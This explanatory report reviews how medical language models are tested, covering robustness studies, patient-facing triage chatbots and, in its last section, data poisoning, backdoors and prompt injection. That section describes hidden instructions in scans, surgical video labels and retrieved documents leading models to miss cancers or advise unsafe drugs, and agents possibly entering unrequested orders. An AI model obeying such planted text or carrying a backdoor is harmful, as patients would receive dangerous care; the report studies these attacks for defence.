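Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than on reasoning. But the altered questions may also be harder, because answering them requires being confident that every other option is wrong instead of just picking the best one. Doctors might score lower on them too, but the study did not test any. It does show that these models often accept a wrong option when the right one is absent, which matters if clinicians ask them to choose from a short list.

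DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. This suggests that newer models may handle altered questions better, since most of the others in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested a later generation on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 all scored between 95% and 98%. But these questions were unaltered, and Bedi and colleagues' results show that a model scoring above 90% can still lose much of its accuracy when questions are changed. GPT-5 also lost accuracy when Gu and colleagues swapped the images in their questions, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model has overcome these weaknesses.

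### How realistic are the tests?

Chang and colleagues reviewed robustness tests of medical language models from January 2023 to September 2025. They found 9,440 articles and selected 33 studies, 27 of them from 2025. At least 17 were still preprints. The review left out tools that only summarise text.

Two physicians judged whether each study's test resembled something that a clinician might plausibly write in routine communication or records. False information alone did not disqualify a test, because real notes contain errors. They classed 11 studies (33%) as plausible, three as mixed and 19 as implausible. They sorted the implausible ones into three types:

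| Problem | Studies | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | A prompt meant to mislead the model, such as asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right | An honest error of memory, handover or documentation in a request for clarification |
| Workflow violation | 3 | An input that no clinical process would produce, such as an artificial marker in place of a medical term | Information that the notes describe as unknown or not documented |
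| Attribute mutation | 1 | An unexplained change to a basic trait, such as swapping the patient's sex | A correction or later update that fits the patient's history |

Nineteen of the 33 studies in the review involved experts, but only eight of those had plausible designs. Nearly all 33 tested isolated prompts, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new information arrives. Harada's three-stage cases, published two days after the review, are closer to that process.

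### Problems with the review's coding

*The MedPerturb Dataset* is the only study in the attribute mutation group. As an example of the violation, the review quotes the study's instruction to swap the gender in a text. The researchers gave that instruction to Llama-3-8B to prepare the cases, and the models under test received only the finished case and a question. The test compares two equally plausible patients, such as a 64-year-old man and a 64-year-old woman who both have a suspected clot, and each patient's sex stays the same throughout treatment.

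Such comparisons can reveal bias that a test on one patient would miss. In *The Medium is the Message*, advice on whether to visit a clinic changed more often for women than for men in most cases when the wording was altered, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. Swaps need care because changing only a patient's sex can produce an odd record, as it would if the woman with the suspected clot were taking hormone replacement therapy, which can raise the risk of clots.

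Gender swaps also account for only 100 of the dataset's 800 versions. The others include changes of tone that a clinic could easily see in patients' messages. This study seems to belong in the review's "mixed" category, which is for studies that combine plausible and implausible tests.

The rule on intentional misrepresentation is harder to apply consistently because it depends on why someone wrote the prompt, and a confused user and a tester can write the same words. Chang and colleagues classed *Cancer-Myth*, a study of patients' questions with false assumptions, as plausible, but classed Chen and colleagues' requests about drug names as implausible. Chen and colleagues argue that a patient could make such a request innocently, either by making a typing error or by not knowing that two names refer to the same drug.

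Five of the studies that the reviewers coded as implausible used "misleading prompts", which the reviewers define as confusing information "within a clinically plausible scenario". One of these studies tested the effect of small talk, which is common in clinics and need not deceive anyone. The five reviewers also had to judge an experiment by four of them, which they classed as plausible and cited as a good example.

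If all five of those studies moved to the plausible group, that group would contain 16 of the 33 studies, or 48%. The review's broader finding that most studies are not fully realistic would still hold, but its figure of one-third depends heavily on debatable decisions.

### What worst-case tests can show

Chang and colleagues call stress tests essential for finding technical weaknesses and want researchers to use them alongside realistic tests. But they object to treating stress test results as evidence about routine care, where clinicians rarely try to make the model fail.

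To see why the objection matters, suppose a hospital sends a model 100,000 questions a year. Of these, 20,000 contain typing errors, and the model gives bad advice in response to 2% of them. Another ten mention a nonexistent test because dictation software garbled a name, and the model elaborates on the test in 66% of those cases. The typing errors lead to 400 pieces of bad advice and the nonexistent tests to about seven, even though the failure rate for nonexistent tests is 33 times as high.

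Those seven could still include the year's most dangerous mistake. At about 100,000 questions a year, a wording that occurs once in 10,000 questions will turn up about ten times, but a sample of a few hundred ordinary questions would probably miss it. Searching for the wordings that cause the worst mistakes can reveal the problem before it affects a patient.

Artificial tests can also be easier to mark. If a request treats two names for the same drug as different drugs, the right response is clear. The medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, by contrast, often disagreed about which patients could safely stay at home. When people disagree about the right answer, a tester can measure whether a model's advice is stable but not whether it is right.

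A high failure rate in a worst-case test can justify a safeguard, but it does not predict how many patients will receive bad advice. To predict that, a hospital also needs to know how often inputs that trigger the failure occur, which it can estimate by sampling its clinicians' requests.

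## Chatbots that advise patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually wants to know what is wrong and how soon they need care. Clinicians call judging how soon a patient needs care triage. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed, such as an emergency department visit for a cold. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

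A junior doctor describing the breathless woman from the previous section would mention her operation, her pulse and her swollen calf. The patient might write only "can't get my breath, could it be stress?", because she doesn't know that surgery ten days ago matters. If the chatbot suggests breathing exercises, she may not spot the mistake, because she has no medical training. She may also send twenty messages over an evening, adding facts as she remembers them, and each reply builds on the ones before it.

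A test has to count both missed emergencies and needless hospital referrals, because a chatbot can avoid one by making more of the other. If 10 of 1,000 users have an emergency, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses none of them but sends 990 people there needlessly.

Testers can choose among four designs:

| Design | Who writes the patient's messages | What it can show | What it leaves out |
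|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The tester | Whether the advice is right when the facts are on the page, and whether one changed detail alters it | How people describe symptoms and what they do with the answer |
| Simulated patients | Another AI model | Whether the chatbot asks for the facts it needs | Much of the variety in what people omit, misread or ignore |
| Real people, invented cases | Volunteers | What people take away from a conversation, compared with a control group | Pain, fear and symptoms they can feel |
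| Observation of real use | Patients | What people ask and, with follow-up, what care they got | What they would have done without the chatbot |

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave invented cases to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. These doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

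The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

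The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case, with no human user involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full case: named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model talking with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Model given the full case: chose the right level of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |

People using the models did much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

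The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the full case, and participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

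Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model first replied correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more detail.

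The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model answering alone could improve its chances by naming more. The gap was much smaller on the level-of-care question, which gives a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. For Llama 3, that smaller gap could be due to chance.

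Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions as the cases from a widely used medical benchmark. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the questions matching a case, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on that case.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

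### Simulated patients

Recruiting over a thousand people for every new version of a chatbot is slow, so testers often have a second AI model play the patient. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes CRAFT-MD, Johri and colleagues' framework for testing whether an AI system can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis.

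In such a test, the tester gives the written case to the simulated patient rather than to the model under test. For the breathless woman, the model would see only her opening complaint and would learn about the operation by asking. The tester then compares the accuracy of the model's diagnoses after these conversations with its accuracy when given the full written cases. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model failed to gather the facts or to put them together. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery exam questions and found such a drop.

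Simulated patients may still be much easier to help than real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, running ten conversations for each combination of case and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

Simulated patients also varied far less than real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores also did not predict which cases people would find hard. Where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on a case, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the margins of error were nearly as large as that difference or larger. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two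 groups' scores.

The simulation's design helps to explain the difference. One model wrote all the patients' messages, so they lacked the variety of several hundred people's accounts. Its instructions were to put the case into everyday language without inventing symptoms, but they did not include forgetting a symptom or focusing on the wrong one. The simulated patient, GPT-4o, also chose the final answer, and it is probably better than most people at recognising a good suggestion.

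A failure with a simulated patient is therefore more informative than a pass, because a chatbot that never asks a cooperative simulated patient about recent surgery is unlikely to learn about it from a frightened real patient.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 of its responses to fixed questions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote each of 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing four details: whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, had a friend or relative who had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and faced an obstacle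 such as lack of transport.

Three physicians set the right level of care. For half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one. These are the results for the cases with one right answer:

| Care needed | Cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
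| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged them in 83 of its 128 responses to cases that could be managed at home (65%). The over-triage was mostly mild, usually advice to schedule an appointment, and ChatGPT Health told none of these patients to go to the emergency department.

The 52% has a narrow basis, because the four emergency cases cover only two conditions. One is an asthma attack and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood:

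| Emergency case | Under-triaged, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 |

The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the original four cases would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in practice, since that depends on which emergencies its users have. But the test does show a specific weakness in the asthma case, where the chatbot's explanations mentioned a sign of failing breathing but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

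When patients could stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged them in 34% of responses if the message included measurements and in 95% if it did not. Most people with a sore throat have no blood results to type in, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

In the cases with two acceptable levels, adding a friend's or relative's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", also raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%, though 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect. However, the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so the test can't rule out a serious disparity.

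The most troubling result is that a banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message included only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. This is a clear robustness failure, because normal blood results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across seven such scenarios with two versions each, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions.

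### How the answer format affects the rate

OpenAI disputed the study, which spokesperson Brianna Bower called "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access.

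The objection about conversations has some merit, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to choose one of four letters without asking any questions first. They argue that the product would be unlikely to do better with real patients, who would give less complete information. But real patients could also supply missing details if the chatbot asked for them.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They ran the 60 published cases, without the 16 variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a single letter or a free answer. Two of the six models also converted the free answers into letters.

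| Wording | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 79% | 50% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first format and the last. Every under-triaged free answer was assigned the letter for care within 24 to 48 hours, although many of them advised more urgent care than that. When the ketoacidosis case included no measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no option for such a conditional plan. About 60% of all free answers made more urgent care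 depend on a fact the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

Free text can also raise the score. In an earlier experiment with a differently worded asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Testers therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

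These results weaken the 52% figure, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health gives safe advice, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models, not the product. Each format also produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate the format's effect on the advice from its effect on how the advice was scored. In the asthma case without measurements, no format led more than 4 of 12 answers to recommend the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians thought this patient needed to go there, but the physician who audited Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results doubted it. A tester could settle such disputes before the test by asking a larger group of emergency doctors to label the cases and setting aside those on which they disagree.

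According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the missing test is a conversation in which the tester writes the patient's replies in advance. For example, whenever the chatbot asked whether an inhaler had helped, it would receive the same scripted answer rather than one improvised by a second AI model. The tester would score the chatbot's advice at the end.

### Repeated answers and newer models

ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements. It was the plainest variant, which described a white man and mentioned no friend's opinion or obstacle to care. A tester who ran only that variant would have recorded a pass. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked each question once, so the result could be due to the details in the message or to chance.

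Asking the same question several times helps to separate the two, and the worst score shows how badly the chatbot can serve an unlucky patient. Suppose five answers to one question score 82, 80, 78, 75 and 20 out of 100. Their average is 67, the average of the lower score in every possible pair is 54, and the worst of all five is 20. Because the worst score tends to fall as the number of answers rises, two chatbots' worst scores are comparable only if the tester asks both the same number of times. A rare failure is also more likely to appear at least once as the number of answers rises. If a chatbot omits an urgent warning in 5% of its answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one omission in 16 answers is 56%.

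Benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench supply the score that this method needs for each answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 5,000 realistic scenarios in 26 specialties, with about 48,000 criteria. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria, and its judgements matched those of doctors about as closely as the doctors' judgements matched each other. Averaging over all the criteria rewards clear and complete answers but can hide a missed emergency, so testers should report failures on the urgent-care criteria separately.

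OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional. The company reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May 2026, performs about as well on OpenAI's health tests as its most advanced models. It also reports that physicians rated the model's answers above those that other physicians wrote with internet access and unlimited time. These are the company's own results, and it uses physicians' feedback both to improve its models and to build the tests. The comparison with physicians did not measure what patients understood or did.

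Outside researchers have begun to test models of this generation. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots gave 150 answers each to patients' questions about breathing problems:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all 150 answers | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Under-triage, 50 high-risk answers | 8% | 16% | 22% |
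| Over-triage, all 150 answers | 5% | 7% | 7% |

All three did worst where mistakes are most dangerous. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four of 50 answers, and even if all 50 were independent, the true rate could be between about 3% and 19%. The rates look much better than ChatGPT Health's, but the cases and scoring differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

Older tests suggest that ChatGPT's triage has become safer. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the details of 37 emergency department patients and found that triage was unsafe in 41% of cases for ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% for ChatGPT 4.0. Triage by Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, was unsafe in 14%.

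Patients who don't use a chatbot may use another imperfect tool, so any test is worth extending to compare the chatbot with such tools. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital. The National Health Service's online checker sent four and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection that the checker classified correctly.

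### Other languages and reading levels

HealthBench includes 49 languages, but an average over all of them could hide poor advice in one. Testers can check for this more directly by giving the chatbot the same cases in two languages. They then compare how often the recommended level of care changes between languages with how often it changes when they repeat a question in one language.

The translation has to preserve the urgency as well as the facts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an independent physician check their 60 rewrites in a patient's voice. The physician found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, and the team replaced them. A translator could easily make similar mistakes, which would look like failures of the chatbot, so a clinician fluent in both languages should check every case before the test.

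Tests should also check the local facts that chatbots give. A chatbot told one participant in the Oxford study, which recruited only people in the United Kingdom, to call Australia's emergency number. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, a bilingual evaluation, found that instructing the chatbot to provide only health information stopped it from inventing details of local services.

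Dialect and literacy tests can follow the same pattern. A British patient who says she "came over all funny" may mean that she nearly fainted. A tester can check whether the chatbot treats both descriptions alike or asks what she meant. The rewording experiments in the previous section suggest that spelling and tone alone can change the advice. Rewording doesn't test whether patients understand the chatbot's answer, so testers also have to show the answer to people with limited reading skills and ask what they would do next. The Oxford participants all spoke English and signed up through an online research platform, so the study probably included few people who struggle to read.

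### Observing real use

Companies can monitor patients' real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers that its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, this figure doesn't show how many errors remain. A monitor for factual errors could also miss an answer that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out necessary advice to go to hospital.

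Studies that follow patients after the conversation give better evidence about harm. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care people intended to seek and the care they got after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The platform reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. Unlike the Oxford participants, these people were deciding about their own symptoms, but the result may not apply to a general chatbot.

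Missed emergencies are also so rare that only very large studies are likely to detect them. If one user in 1,000 has an emergency and the chatbot under-triages 5% of emergencies, a study of 10,000 users would include an average of 0.5 missed emergencies. Follow-up questionnaires could miss these cases because the patient may be too ill to reply. Researchers would need to link conversations to hospital and death records, with the patients' consent.

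## Corrupted training data and hidden instructions

People can also deliberately make a medical model fail. They could corrupt the data it learns from, alter the model before a hospital installs it, or hide instructions in something it will read. Tests with typing errors and blurred scans don't measure this risk, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random.

### Who could tamper with a model, and when

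Xian and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's development from attacks on a model in use. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that the model learns during training. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input, then fails in the way the attacker intended.

Prompt injection requires no access to the model's training. The attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, and the model may follow them against its user's interest. This is possible because a language model receives a doctor's request and an attached letter as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the doctor's instructions from any in the letter. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, consider prompt injection likely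 to be a fundamental problem of such models that developers cannot easily fix.

| Stage | Who could tamper | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes text or images that developers collect | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Supplied model | Whoever retrains or distributes a shared model | False facts or a backdoor |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the hospital's guidelines or a web page that the product searches | Prompt injection or false content |
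| Images and messages | Patients, outside imaging centres, hospital insiders, criminals on the network | Prompt injection |

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often reuse shared models because training a large one is expensive. One corrupted model could therefore affect many tools. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this danger in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks through both prompts and further training. An earlier study that Xian and colleagues cite planted a backdoor in MedCLIP, a model for medical images and text, and used noise to trigger it.

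### Poisoned medical text

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated data poisoning in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. TechSpot reports that they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three topics. The resulting models were more likely to produce misinformation on that topic and also generated more harmful content on unrelated medical subjects.

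Even when the researchers reduced the amount of misinformation to 0.001%, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. An unpoisoned model also makes mistakes, so this figure alone does not show how much harm the poisoning did. However, NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at this level.

It describes the 0.001% as a share of the training data. In a collection of 100 million web pages, that would be 1,000 pages, which one determined person could publish. The attacker would still need developers to collect those pages and keep them after filtering.

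NYU Langone also reports that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. One likely reason is that their questions cover many topics. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about vaccines, and a model normally gets 800 right. If poisoning makes it miss five more of the vaccine questions, its score falls from 80% to 79.5%, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also test only whether a model can recognise the right option, while patients and doctors read its free-text answers. A backdoor would be even harder to find, because the score would not change unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

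As a defence, the team checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relations, such as which drug treats which disease. Because the relations are fixed, the check does not depend on another language model's judgement. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in near real time.

The check misses about 8 in 100 harmful answers, and its detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a poisoned model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the check wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would catch 92 harmful answers but also flag 4,995 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A hospital would need to know both the detection rate and the false alarm rate before relying on such a check.

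Attackers can also target the graph. Developers build these graphs from medical literature, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether an attacker could corrupt them with malicious content generated by a language model. Xian and colleagues cite an attack on biomedical entities that affected an entire graph. A graph is an independent check only if its facts come from sources that the attacker could not also reach.

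### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues collected images, including scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked four general-purpose models to describe the images, with and without a hidden instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, hidden instruction |
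|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o reported 78% of the lesions without the attack but only 11% with it. Instructions that a person would struggle to see worked about as well as obvious ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though hiding them with low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models. Instructions placed in the image before the one being assessed did less harm overall, but they still matter for radiology tools, which often receive an earlier scan for comparison.

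The models did poorly at this task even without an attack, given that doctors would consider all of these lesions highly suspicious. Every image showed a cancer, so the study also can't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm. It provides good evidence that hidden text can override what a model would otherwise report, but it doesn't show how a product built for cancer detection would perform.

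The researchers tried three defences. They instructed the models to behave ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and combined the two. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became significantly less vulnerable. With the ethical instruction, attacks on it succeeded in 15 of 54 scenarios, down from 35. A second copy of the same model is a weak safeguard because it reads the same image, so the hidden instruction can mislead it too.

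Chang and colleagues reviewed robustness tests, 39% of which used adversarial prompts, and classed this experiment as clinically implausible. But a security test has to be judged by whether an attacker could plausibly do the same thing.

### False text in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended the work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They gave four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked, for example, whether a sponge was still in the abdomen or bleeding was visible. They then added a false answer, either to the written question or as a label on the video.

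| Model | Accuracy, no attack | False statement in the question | False label throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

A false label in a single frame lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy to 44% when that frame came first in the clip and to 39% when it came last. Most clips had about 750 frames, so the surgical team would be unlikely to notice one altered frame.

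The false statements in the question are closer to a colleague's mistake than to a hidden command, because the model had no way to know that the surgeon hadn't written them. The labels are also debatable, because they imitated the display of an automatic detection system, and a model might reasonably give some weight to a second system's result. The best response would be to report the conflict, as Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did by warning that the label did not match the video.

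In five of the detection tasks, which made up half of the clips, the object or bleeding was always present, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on them without an attack. The researchers partly addressed this by testing ten more clips without bleeding. A false bleeding label lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on these clips from 70% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. An attacker could therefore cause false alarms as well as missed emergencies, although ten clips are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

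When the models were under attack, asking them to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The false label also corrupted the intermediate assessments. This weakens one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues propose, a monitor that raises an alert when a model's reasoning contradicts its verdict, because the two may agree if the label has altered both.

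### Conversations, documents and agents

Text-only products face the same problem. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. Prompt injection led the models to recommend unsafe treatment in 94.4% of trials. It still succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the scenarios with the greatest potential for harm, which included drugs that pregnant women must not take, such as thalidomide.

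Success rates don't distinguish attacks that would harm a patient from those that would merely make an answer worse. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark with 9,697 cases, therefore uses a language model to grade the severity of the harm in each response. It covers instructions in the user's message and in documents that the product retrieves. Across 13 models, attacks through retrieved documents produced a larger share of moderate failures. A hospital that compared products only by attack success could choose the one with fewer but more dangerous failures. *MPIB* also includes harmless requests, because a defence that blocks every mention of a drug dose would stop attacks but make the product useless.

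A hidden instruction can do more harm to an agent's work than to a model that only produces text, because an agent can act on what it reads. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated health record system, where they can read notes, test results and prescriptions, and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A hidden instruction could mislead such an agent into entering a wrong order in a patient's record.

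*PhysicianBench* measures competence, not resistance to attack, but its design would suit a security test. Each task runs on its own isolated server, so a tester could add an unauthorised instruction to a fictional patient's notes without endangering anyone. The tester would then compare the final record with one from an untampered run and count the orders, messages and referrals that nobody requested. Reading only the agent's closing summary would not be enough, since it might omit them.

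### What clinicians can find by red teaming

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists wrote 376 difficult prompts based on realistic care situations. The researchers ran the prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, and medical student reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy.

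Mixed teams are good at finding failures that a fixed set of questions would miss. For example, ChatGPT said it was not acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place when asked directly, but it wrote a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer when the request said the doctor would leave it in the lobby of the patient's office. ChatGPT would have passed a benchmark that included only the direct question.

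The participants were looking for weaknesses, so the 20.1% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also does not measure resistance to attack, because the organisers told participants not to include adversarial commands that would never occur in real care. Such an exercise can prove that a kind of failure exists, but it can't rule out others. Even if every response had been good, another group might have found failures that this one missed, particularly in other languages, as all the prompts were in English.

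The prompts are also useful for retesting. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 279 of them, but at least one of the three newer versions responded inappropriately to 81 of those (29%). Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each version answered each prompt only once and a failure by any of the three newer ones counted. The newer versions still did better overall, with 16% to 20% of responses inappropriate compared with 26% for GPT-3.5.

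### Why ordinary failure rates do not cover attacks

Let *p(x)* be the share of ordinary cases in which an input *x* occurs, and *f(x)* the chance that the model fails on it. The ordinary failure rate is the sum over all inputs:

R = Σ p(x) × f(x)

An attacker ignores *p(x)* and looks for the input with the highest *f(x)*. The ordinary rate does set some limit on this, because no single term can be larger than the total. It follows that:

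f(x) ≤ R ÷ p(x)

Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases. If an input accounts for 1% of those cases, the model can fail on it at most 10% of the time. But if the input occurs once in a million cases, the model could fail on it every time and still have a failure rate of 0.1%.

Testing more ordinary cases hardly helps to detect a backdoor. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on such cases is below about 0.1%. But a model with a backdoor would pass the same test if none of the cases contained the trigger.

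Attackers can also try repeatedly. An attack that works once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300, if the attempts are independent. Ordinary errors are scattered among patients, but an attack that works at one hospital may work at every other hospital that uses the same product.

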